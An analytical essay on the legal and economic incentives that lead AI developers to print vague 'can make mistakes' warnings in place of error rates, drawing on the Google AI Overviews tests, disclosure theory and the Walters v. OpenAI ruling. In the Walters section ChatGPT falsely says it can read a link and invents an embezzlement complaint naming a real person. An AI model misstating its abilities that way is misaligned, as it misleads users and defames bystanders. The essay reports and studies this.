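# Legal incentives that push AI developers toward vague descriptions of system reliability

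## Statements about reliability and the laws that apply to them

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes present false statements as fact, and researchers call these outputs hallucinations. The developer, meaning the company that builds the model or system, can issue a general warning that errors are possible, usually worded as "can make mistakes", without stating how often they occur, where or how serious they are. Or it can make an informative disclosure, which gives the task, the error rate and the test used to measure it, so that a reader can estimate the chance of error for a given use. Most of what ordinary users see is a general warning. Habit and marketing may explain that, and so may the law, since a court or regulator can compare a precise number with events much more easily than a vague phrase.

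### One product, two descriptions

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with many search results, are a convenient example because both kinds of statement exist for them. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, quotes the fine print under each summary, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* uses blunter wording ("can and will make mistakes") but also gives no number.

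The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews. Oumi used an automated browser to run Google searches for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. It saved each overview and the passages it cited. The language model GPT-5 then judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

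The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. However, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked websites did not fully support 56% of the correct Gemini 3 answers, compared with 37% for Gemini 2. Only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

The warning that a system "can make mistakes" is equally true whether it errs once in ten answers or once in ten thousand. The 91% figure shows that the first rate is closer, at least for hard factual questions. Google also advises users to check an overview by clicking its links, but Oumi's 56% figure indicates that the links often can't confirm an answer even when it is right.

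Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains some wrong reference answers and its questions are unlike what people search for. Oumi replied that on a smaller set of the same questions, which Google itself has fact-checked, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA result. This answers the complaint about wrong reference answers fairly well, but not the one about unrepresentative questions, since the smaller set comes from the same pool.

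Oumi's analysis has other gaps. It scored an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it added a false detail. Oumi could analyse only overviews whose cited passages it could locate, and it could not see everything Google had given the model. Its staff checked the AI judges by hand, but on small samples (25 accurate overviews in the example it gives). A 9% error rate on trivia also does not show how often overviews are wrong about medicine or tax, or how much harm the errors do.

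Other writers soon applied the 9% figure too broadly. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, multiplied it by Google's five trillion searches a year, assumed that half of them produce an overview, and estimated that about 225 billion summaries a year are false or misleading. This estimate also assumes that ordinary searches fail as often as deliberately difficult questions do, which Google disputes.

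Changing the test can also change the result substantially. Oumi, using SimpleQA questions, found that the cited sources failed to support a third of all individual claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent study, used 55,393 trending searches instead and found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims were unsupported. Both figures describe the same product, so a developer that wanted to publish a single error rate would have to choose between numbers like these and defend the choice.

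### Where developers describe reliability

The reliability statement most users see is the notice in the interface, and OpenAI's notice has become less specific over time. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, quoted that year's version, which warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", and called it clearly inadequate. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, quote the standard version as "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

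Help pages, a click or two away, give more detail. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, including fabricated quotations and references to nonexistent sources, and warns that "Confidence isn't reliability". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* acknowledges that its model Claude "can occasionally" produce such responses. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* acknowledges that Gemini "can hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual". These pages describe the kinds of error to look for but give no rate for any of them.

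Some of the industry regards a general warning as enough. One of Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products is to make clear how well the system can do what it can do. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of worked examples, presents Gemini's general warning as a way to follow this guideline. That reading is generous, because a user who has read the warning still doesn't know how well Gemini performs any given task.

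Terms of service are contracts, and their statements about reliability also serve as disclaimers, which are meant to limit legal responsibility whether or not they inform users. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree that output "may not always be accurate" and that they will not treat it as a "sole source of truth". OpenAI provides the service "as is", does not warrant that it is accurate, and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the previous twelve months' fees. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are similar, with a cap of $100 or six months' fees. They also include a more useful warning than most, that outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" because of their detail. In its additional terms for generative AI, Google warns of "inaccurate or offensive" content. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes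 a clause in Google's main terms against relying on its services for medical, legal or financial advice.

The pattern extends beyond these companies. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that providers consistently gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for its correctness. He also observed that software developers may encounter these obligations only once, when they open an account.

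Advertising, by contrast, is meant to persuade people to rely on the product, so it can conflict with disclaimers in the terms of use. TechBriefly reported in *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026) that Microsoft's terms of use described its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only" while the company was selling it to corporate customers. Microsoft called the wording "legacy language" and promised to change it.

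Developers do publish figures on reliability, mostly in documents written for specialists. When they release a model, they announce its results on benchmarks such as SimpleQA, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They often also issue a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks that sometimes includes measured error rates. A developer may therefore publish an error rate in a long technical document and a general warning in the chat window, for the same model on the same day. Any theory of why developers are vague has to explain why they do both.

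### What makes a statement informative

An informative disclosure differs from a general warning in that the developer gives a figure for a specific task, names the test that produced it, and keeps the disclosure up to date.

An error rate is not much use without a description of the test that produced it. In 2025 the Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 model still gave incorrect responses about 10% of the time. That is better than "can make mistakes", but it doesn't specify which responses were counted. A student checking a date and an accountant asking about depreciation cannot both face a one-in-ten risk, and without knowing the test, neither can tell whose risk the number describes. OpenAI's help page has the opposite weakness, because it identifies kinds of error but gives no rates for them.

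Oumi's two rounds show why the date matters. In about four months, one change of model cut the share of wrong answers from 15% to 9% and raised the share of correct answers that lacked full support from 37% to 56%. By February, a notice with the October figures would have overstated the first share and understated the second.

A single overall error rate can mislead, partly because it is an average weighted by how often each type of question is asked. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90% of the questions put to a chatbot are simple and it gets 2% of them wrong, while 10% are legal and it gets 40% of them wrong. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. Almost no user faces that risk, because it is 2% for someone asking simple questions and 40% for someone asking only about their lease, whom the overall rate would falsely reassure. The overall rate also rises if legal questions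 become a larger share of the total, even if the system hasn't changed. It also counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one error each.

A true reliability figure can mislead, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers simply to publish more numbers. It also gives a cautious company lawyer a legitimate reason not to publish any.

Users ask for this information. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so most would learn nothing new from a notice saying that it does. When the researchers asked what else people wanted to know, one respondent asked about the first two properties: "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?"

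### The areas of law involved

Several older bodies of law, rather than a single statute, govern what a developer says about reliability. They attach consequences to different features of a statement.

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. For developers, the issue is whether a general warning excuses a false output about a real person. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that a Munich court rejected the argument that it does, and treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on to their loss, such as a chatbot's wrong account of a refund policy.

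How advertising and warranty law apply to a claim depends on how specific it is. Courts dismiss vague praise ("remarkably reliable") as puffery, which is too indefinite to count as a factual claim. A seller's specific factual statement, however, can become an express warranty, a binding promise about the product. Consumer protection agencies, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission in the United States, require advertisers to have evidence (substantiation) for a factual claim before they make it. Investors can also sue over misleading statements.

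The duty to warn, by contrast, obliges a maker to tell users about foreseeable dangers they would not otherwise know about, so silence or vagueness can itself breach the duty. Under the rules of evidence, which apply in all of these areas, a claimant may be able to obtain an error rate the developer has measured and use it to show what the developer knew.

How much a developer's knowledge matters depends on the standard of liability. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which depends largely on what the defendant knew, tested and disclosed. Under strict liability, a defendant is responsible for harm without proof of carelessness, usually because a product was defective. A record of careful testing is therefore less of a defence, although a poor warning may still count as the defect.

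Who made the statement also matters. The developer builds the system, and the deployer offers it to its own customers. Google is both for AI Overviews. An airline that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is only a deployer, and its passengers have probably never seen or agreed to the developer's terms. An error rate that the developer gives the airline may be the only reliability information either company provides, and the airline has its own reasons to give passengers a vaguer description.

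### The hypothesis

These rules together may make a general warning legally safer for a developer than an informative disclosure, though this still has to be tested. On this view, a developer that publishes an error rate risks claims for misrepresentation and breach of warranty, must be able to support the figure if a regulator demands evidence, and proves that it knew of the problem, while gaining little legal protection.

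Several findings would count against the claim that the law encourages vague descriptions of reliability. Courts might give general warnings no weight, or hold developers liable because a warning was too vague. Developers might win cases because they disclosed specific risks. Or companies might publish detailed error rates for years without anyone using those rates against them, in which case the legal danger of publishing them is largely theoretical.

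It is harder to establish that developers are vague because of the law. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, has given a different reason for the advice to double-check. He told an interviewer that it will stay until the product is provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain. This is weak evidence either way, since a product executive is unlikely to cite legal reasons. Marketing would also produce much the same wording. Kelley and colleagues found that respondents disliked text that dwelt on AI getting things wrong, and a company with no legal concerns could conclude from this that it should not display an error rate next to the chat box. A better test is to compare settings with the same commercial motive but different legal rules. If developers write equally vague notices under both rules, the law is probably not the cause.

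## Why a vague statement can cost a developer less than a precise one

Economists showed in the early 1980s why a seller with a good product should not want to be vague about it. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of low quality, and every seller except the worst will publish its evidence. Most developers nevertheless show their users only a general warning, so at least one assumption behind this argument must fail for AI systems. Legal liability is one of several possible reasons.

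### Why silence should not pay

Suppose three developers sell chatbots (the numbers here are invented). A's chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong, B's 10% and C's 25%. A buyer who knew each chatbot's error rate would pay $30 a month for A's, $12 for B's and $6 for C's. Buyers know the three rates but not which chatbot has which, and all three developers say only that their chatbot can make mistakes.

Buyers will then pay the average, $16, for any of the systems. A can do better by publishing its error rate and charging $30. Once it does, buyers know that a developer offering only a general warning must be B or C, so they will pay that developer only $9, the average of $12 and $6. B can now do better by publishing too and charging $12. Buyers can then infer C's rate, so C gets $6 whether it publishes or not.

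This process is called unravelling, and it doesn't require competition. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a single seller whose closed boxes might each hold zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples in a box, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more.

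In the general version, Grossman treats a statement as a set of possible qualities that must include the true one, so a seller can be vague but cannot lie. Suppose sellers of high and low quality make the same statement. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay less than they would for a product they knew was high quality. But the high-quality seller could have got the full price by stating its exact quality, so it would not have made the shared statement. Sellers of different quality therefore never make the same statement, and buyers always learn the truth. On this account, a developer gains almost nothing by saying that its system "can make mistakes", because that is consistent with nearly every possible error rate.

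Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which facts to report. His report can be precise or "very vague", but never false. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that someone can check the claim afterwards, and that buyers know the seller has the information. None of these assumptions is safe for AI systems. Grossman gives the weight of a diamond as an example of a claim that is easy to check. An error rate is harder to check because it depends on the test, as the conflicting figures for Google's AI Overviews show.

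Disclosure costs alone can stop the unravelling. Suppose publishing an error rate costs each of the three developers $8 per customer. A still publishes, because it keeps $22, more than the $16 it would get if everyone stayed vague. B would keep only $4 by publishing, so it does better to stay vague and get the same $9 price as C. If publishing cost $25, A would stay vague as well. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out the general case in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his finding that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before a firm will disclose it. Verrecchia later found that this threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more damage. A developer whose error rate is hard to pin down therefore loses less by staying silent.

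Silence is also less damaging if buyers can't tell whether a seller has the information. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) studied managers who withhold information that would change their company's share price. The explanation associated with his work is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose there are many developers of each of the three types, half of each type have tested their systems to measure their error rates, and publishing is free again. The tested type A developers will publish. The silent group is then made up of all the untested developers, whose systems are worth $16 on average, and the tested developers of types B and C, whose systems are worth $9 on average. Untested developers make up 60% of this group, so buyers will pay 0.6 × $16 + 0.4 × $9, or $13.20, for a system whose developer is silent.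 That is more than the $12 a type B developer would get by publishing, so the tested developers of types B and C stay silent.

This applies to some AI disclosures better than others. Buyers know that the large developers have run general accuracy tests because the developers announce the results. Buyers are much less likely to know whether a developer has measured how often its chatbot misreads a lease, so a developer that has measured this can appear not to have done so.

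### Adding liability

Liability can add to the cost of a precise statement, but it can also add to the cost of a vague one. For a developer, the cost of making a statement about reliability is roughly:

*claims for harm + cost of testing + expected cost of being held to have misstated − extra sales*

The expected cost is the chance of such a finding multiplied by its cost. The table compares a general warning with a published error rate, in millions of dollars. The numbers are again invented, based on the assumptions that users check answers more carefully when they see an error rate, which reduces harm, and that injured users can recover half of their losses from the developer.

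| | General warning | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm to users | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Claims the developer pays (half the harm) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Testing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of a misstatement (20% × 10) | 0 | 2.0 |
| Extra sales | 0 | −1.0 |
| **Cost to the developer** | **4.0** | **4.5** |

The developer saves $0.5 million by being vague, even though publishing the error rate would prevent $2 million of harm for $0.5 million of testing. The developer pays for only half the harm, so half the benefit of preventing it goes to users. The misstatement term then makes publishing more expensive than being vague. Without that term, publishing would cost only $2.5 million and the developer would do it.

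A court could find that even an honest developer misstated its system's reliability. A model change can make an accurate figure wrong by the time someone relies on it, and a claimant can argue that the test didn't resemble what users actually do. A 20% chance of such a finding may therefore be more plausible than it seems, but both the 20% and the $10 million are guesses, and the result depends on them.

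Legal rules can change several of these terms. Courts and legislatures influence how much of the harm users can recover, for example by deciding whether to enforce the liability caps in terms of service. When users can recover more, publishing the error rate becomes more attractive, because it reduces the harm that the developer pays for. The recoverable share may also differ between the two statements, although the example assumes it is the same. A published error rate might help a claimant prove that the developer knew about the problem, or it might help the developer prove that it gave a proper warning.

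If a regulator required testing, developers would pay for it whatever they then said. Many already test for their own reasons, and without the testing cost, the two statements in the example cost the same. The law can also reduce the misstatement term by specifying an acceptable test or by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for a related problem, the disclosure of a risk before anyone has a fix for it. They thought that without such protection, developers and evaluators might have strong reasons to suppress the information. Finally, a court or regulator could raise the cost of vagueness, which the example sets at zero, by treating a general warning as inadequate or misleading.

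The law has less control over how users respond. If they ignored the error rate and harm stayed at $8 million, publishing the rate would cost the developer $5.5 million. If a low rate made users check less, publishing it would cost even more.

Punishing silence may not produce more figures either. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled a firm whose value moves between high and low over time. The manager sees each change and must pay to disclose good news, but can disclose bad news for free. If the manager hides bad news and it comes out another way, the firm may face costly litigation. Investors know this, so they take silence as a sign that there is no bad news. The manager then has less reason to pay to disclose good news, and does so only when the firm is badly undervalued. Marinovic and Varas don't regard this as a failure, since investors learn something from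 silence and the firm saves the cost of disclosure. They suggest that the model also applies to sellers certifying product quality. If so, a developer facing strict liability for concealment might say less about a good error rate.

Grossman expected broad duties to disclose to have a different side effect, which is that sellers would disclose too much. After something goes wrong, a buyer can sue over an undisclosed fact and search the seller's records for evidence. Sellers who anticipate this disclose so many facts, many of them irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal quality. A help page that lists every type of error but gives no rates would be a mild example. Grossman also warned readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with "extreme caution", because his result does not hold when disclosure is costly.

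### Why firms may test less if they must disclose

Developers also decide what to measure, and therefore how much they know about their systems. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modeled this decision in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm sells a different product and doesn't initially know how much harm the product causes. It can pay to test it, at a cost that varies between firms. Consumers know the general distribution of risks but can't see whether a given firm has tested. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must reveal whatever it learns but doesn't have to learn anything.

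When firms are not liable for harm and may choose whether to disclose, they publish good results and hide bad ones. Silence makes consumers only moderately suspicious, because some silent firms haven't tested. Firms with bad results therefore "ride on the coattails" of the untested ones, as Polinsky and Shavell put it. Mandatory disclosure ends this and gives consumers everything that firms know, but firms then choose to learn less.

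When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests is equally likely to be type A, B or C. Type A publishes its result and gets $30, while types B and C stay silent and get $13.20. The average is $18.80, compared with $13.20 for a developer that doesn't test, so testing is worth up to $5.60 per customer. When disclosure is mandatory, a developer that tests gets $30, $12 or $6, depending on its type, which averages $16. A developer that doesn't test also gets $16, because buyers now know it has no result to hide. Testing then gains the developer nothing, because it can no longer hide a bad result and buyers no longer penalise it for not testing.

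The effect is less extreme in the full model, because a firm that has tested can adjust its price to the result and so still gains from the information. But Polinsky and Shavell prove that this gain is always smaller under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure. If demand is linear, the gain under mandatory disclosure is exactly half of the information's value to society. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad results, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so consumers hear about more of the good ones. Either rule can therefore be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

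AI developers would probably cut little of their testing for general accuracy, because they need those measurements to build the product and they advertise the results. They might cut more of the tests that serve mainly to reveal a danger, such as how often a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose. Regulators could require those tests directly, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if governments could regulate testing perfectly. Their examples show that real rules fall well short of that. US regulations, for instance, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

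Making firms liable for negligence doesn't change these results in the model. Firms take exactly as much care as courts require, so they never have to pay damages, and consumers still bear the losses. This result assumes that courts set the right standard and apply it without error. It also covers only care in making the product, not any duty to disclose.

Strict liability changes the results because the firm pays for all harm regardless of fault, so consumers don't need to know the risk before buying. Hiding a bad result then doesn't increase sales, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. Consumers still get the information through the price, since a firm that learns its product is dangerous expects to pay more claims and charges more.

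Polinsky and Shavell add that when users can prevent harm by taking precautions, a strictly liable firm wants to disclose even bad news. The firm pays for the accidents, and it also loses sales if using the product safely takes too much effort. This point matters more for chatbots, where much depends on whether users check the answers. A developer that had to pay for every wrong drug dose would want pharmacists to check doses carefully without wasting time checking everything else. A general warning can't focus their checking this way, but error rates for each task might. The incentive works only if users who fail to take reasonable care lose their right to compensation, since otherwise they would have little reason to check. In the invented example, if all the harm were recoverable, disclosing the error rate would cost the developer $7.5 million, while giving the general warning would cost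 $8 million.

Consumer chatbots are currently closer to the model without liability. If courts enforce the liability caps in developers' terms of service, users bear most of their own losses, and developers have a reason to withhold bad results.

### Whether competition rewards precision

The main counterargument is that buyers want reliable systems, so a developer that can demonstrate reliability should win customers. Grossman considered this obvious for markets that new sellers can enter freely, because a good seller would never let buyers confuse it with bad ones. The worked example assumed that publishing the error rate brings in $1 million of extra sales. Publishing becomes cheaper than giving a general warning once those sales exceed $1.5 million, a very small amount for a large developer. A developer that gives only a general warning should also publish its rate if it loses more than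 $0.5 million of sales because competitors publish theirs.

Developers compete on published figures, but they choose which figures to publish. Milgrom found that when the buyer in his sales model can absorb only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI markets, where suppliers can highlight the benchmarks on which they do well and say less about limitations or about how performance drops on unfamiliar tasks. This competition produces precise claims, but users still don't learn from them how often the system will fail at a particular job.

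Developers may also have easier ways to win users. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the unravelling argument to AI and concludes that it fails when designers can increase use through flattery and signals of trustworthiness, without making answers easier to verify. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies a real weakness in the case for competition, which holds only if buyers reward evidence of reliability more than the appearance of it.

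A seller who finds quality hard to describe can offer a guarantee instead. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A client learns more from that fee than from a long account of past cases. In his model, buyers should distrust any seller who offers less than a full warranty. Yet chatbot developers generally supply their products "as is", and customers buy them anyway. Grossman was surprised that sellers in general didn't offer warranties more often.

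The cost formula helps explain why a developer might publish error rates in a technical report but show only a general warning beside the chat box. Readers of technical reports are often comparing models, so a good figure can bring in sales, and few ordinary users could claim to have relied on it. People who see the notice beside the chat box have usually chosen the product already, so a figure there would win few new customers, but it would give every user a specific statement to rely on. However, the difference in sales could produce this pattern on its own. Liability contributes only if courts and regulators treat a precise figure more harshly than a general warning.

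## Defamation and the general warning as a defence

When people sue AI developers for defamation, the developers point to their general warnings, so these cases show how much protection courts think the words "can make mistakes" give. This defence is difficult because the injured person is usually not the user. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour has accepted the terms of service and may have read the notice under the chat box, but the neighbour has done neither. The warning therefore can't limit the neighbour's rights as a contract term might. It can help the developer only by changing how the reader understands the output, or by showing that the developer took care.

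In the United States, a claimant generally has to show a false statement of fact about them that reached someone else, some fault by the defendant, and harm. A private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

### The journalist's queries in Walters v. OpenAI

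Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia over output that ChatGPT gave one user, Frederick Riehl. Riehl is a journalist who edits a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He wanted a summary of the complaint in a lawsuit that the foundation filed against the attorney general of Washington state on 3 May 2023. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what he did. This is OpenAI's account, but the parties disagreed mainly about what Riehl believed, and much less about the sequence of events.

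Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and entered only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using. He entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked whether it could read the link, ChatGPT said it could, and its new summary identified the embezzler as Mark Walters. ChatGPT then generated the full text of a complaint in this nonexistent case.

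Riehl then checked the accusation. The case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and an online search found nothing. When he asked about news reports, ChatGPT's reply was that its knowledge ended in September 2021. The head of the foundation told him that the whole story was invented, and Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters each re-entered his prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation again.

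OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. He had agreed twice to terms of use that mentioned incorrect output, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT's notice appeared under the text box throughout the chat. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers.

### The grounds of the decision

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes three separate grounds for her decision.

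Cason held first that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably take a statement as describing actual facts about the claimant, and she applied it to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Such a reader would have seen OpenAI's disclaimers and learned in the chat that ChatGPT couldn't open the link and had no information about recent events. She added that Riehl himself did not believe the output.

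Her second ground was fault. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, which quotes the order at length, Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce hallucinations led the industry, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the passage in which Cason based her finding of reasonable care on OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its "robust and recurrent warnings to users".

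Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that Walters had found no case holding a publisher negligent merely for knowing that it can make a mistake. She pointed out that his rule would impose strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every false output however hard it had worked to prevent them. Every newspaper knows that some of its stories will turn out to be wrong, and whether it is negligent depends on what it did about that risk.

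Cason also found that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, someone who has joined a particular public debate, in his case over gun rights. He therefore had to prove actual malice. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes her reason for rejecting this part of his claim, which was that he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes errs did not amount to actual malice.

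The last ground was damages. Georgia law can presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but Cason held that Walters had rebutted the presumption by testifying that he suffered no harm. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction and had not shown actual malice.

### How much the warnings mattered

Even if OpenAI had shown Riehl no warnings, it would still have won on damages, because Walters testified that he had lost nothing. It would very probably have won on actual malice too, since nobody at the company knew about the output. The warnings were one of two grounds for finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, but without them Walters would still have had no evidence of the standard of care that OpenAI had allegedly failed to meet.

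Only the first ground really depends on the warnings, and their effect is hard to separate from that of what Riehl already knew. He had the real complaint and a press release about it. He knew Walters well and, as a member of the foundation's board, knew that Walters had never been its treasurer. Almost no other user would be so well placed to recognise a chatbot's false accusation.

Even so, Riehl may have half believed it. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes his testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he hadn't believed ChatGPT's message about having no internet access, because its later replies seemed to show the opposite. If that is right, repeated warnings did not stop an experienced user from suspecting a friend of a crime for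 part of an afternoon. Cason answered that a reasonable user would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. That reasoning fits Riehl, who did verify it, but it applies less well to a reader who becomes suspicious and avoids the person without checking.

The warnings also differed a lot in how informative they were to him. The line under the text box applied equally to the accurate summary he had just received and to the invented one. The messages about internet access and the 2021 cut-off gave him a reason to distrust the invented summary in particular. They contained no error rate, but they were much closer to an informative disclosure, and Cason relied on them as well as the general disclaimers. This is some evidence against the idea that the law favours vagueness, because in this case the specific statements helped the developer at least as much as the vague ones.

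Other courts may give the decision little weight. Goldman's blog called the lawsuit "terrible" and said its weakness limits what anyone can learn from the case. It added that if disclaimers alone can defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this type will fail.

### Whether an error rate would have helped OpenAI

An error rate could have affected each ground differently. Suppose OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT summarised documents correctly 97% of the time (an invented figure). Riehl would then have had better reason to take the summary as fact, which would have weakened OpenAI's argument about meaning. A general warning doesn't weaken the argument in this way, because it is compatible with any level of trust. But a separate error rate for links that the model couldn't open would presumably have been close to 100%, and publishing it would have strengthened the argument.

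On negligence, the decision gives developers little reason to fear publishing a reliability figure. Walters used OpenAI's warnings against it. He argued in his brief that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading falsehoods, and compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not". He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The court still did not find OpenAI negligent, and putting a number on the same admission should not have changed that.

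Published error rates could, however, have given Walters the comparison he lacked. If a rival's chatbot had made half as many false accusations on the same test, he could have argued that a careful developer would have matched it. Goldman's blog pointed out that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the industry standard and will therefore tend to meet it, while smaller developers may not. Publishing error rates would probably help the developers with the best results and hurt the others, much as in the economic models of disclosure.

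Actual malice requires awareness that the statement was probably false, and an overall error rate is poor evidence of that. If a system gets 10% of its answers wrong, any given answer is, without further information, 90% likely to be right. The developer's risk grows as the category of answers being measured gets narrower. If it had measured a 60% error rate for accusations of crime against named people, it would know that the next such accusation was more likely false than true. A claimant could then argue that the developer published the accusation knowing it was probably false.

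Riehl's second chat was close to this situation. OpenAI knew that this version of ChatGPT could not open links, so any summary of a linked document had to be a guess. Walters mostly argued from ChatGPT's general tendency to invent things, and Cason wanted evidence about the specific output, so she might have rejected the narrower argument too. The chat still shows how the same detailed knowledge could help a developer dispute defamatory meaning but also help a claimant prove fault. Keeping the figure private would not remove the risk of being found at fault, since a claimant may be able to obtain internal test records.

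A more informative disclosure, such as a published rate, would probably not have changed the result in Walters, because OpenAI won on every ground with the disclosures it had already made.

### Whether a general warning should excuse a specific falsehood

Two years before the ruling, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models* (2023) that existing defamation law could make AI developers liable for their systems' output. In an extract on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, his first point about disclaimers is that they can't work as waivers. Users may give up their own rights by accepting the terms, but not those of the person the output defames.

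His second point is that people have never escaped liability by admitting that they might be wrong. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, he imagined telling someone that "rumor has it" that a man has a conviction for child pornography. The phrase is a kind of disclaimer, since everyone knows that rumours are often false, but the speaker is still liable. On The Volokh Conspiracy he made the same point with an invented newspaper, the Daily Tattler, which warns readers that its stories are only rumour. He allowed that there might be a policy reason to treat OpenAI more leniently than the Tattler, but he did not find one in standard libel law.

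This argument seems right about how reputations suffer. A parent who thinks there is a 30% chance that a babysitter has a conviction for assault will hire someone else. A general warning may lower the parent's confidence in the claim from 90% to 70%, or even to 30%, but the babysitter still loses the job.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh suggested that the strongest argument against his own position, and for immunity, is that AI output gives users a useful first attempt at their research. On this view, a chatbot's answer is a lead, and users who follow it up will find the errors, as Riehl did. The argument's weakness is that it depends on users checking the answer, which a general warning encourages but does not ensure.

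Clay Calvert, the legal scholar who wrote the AEI article, thinks Walters gives everyone the right incentives. Developers benefit from warning users repeatedly and from reducing errors, since Cason relied on both. Journalists have a reason to check a chatbot's claims before repeating them, because a newspaper that prints a falsehood is much easier to sue than the developer.

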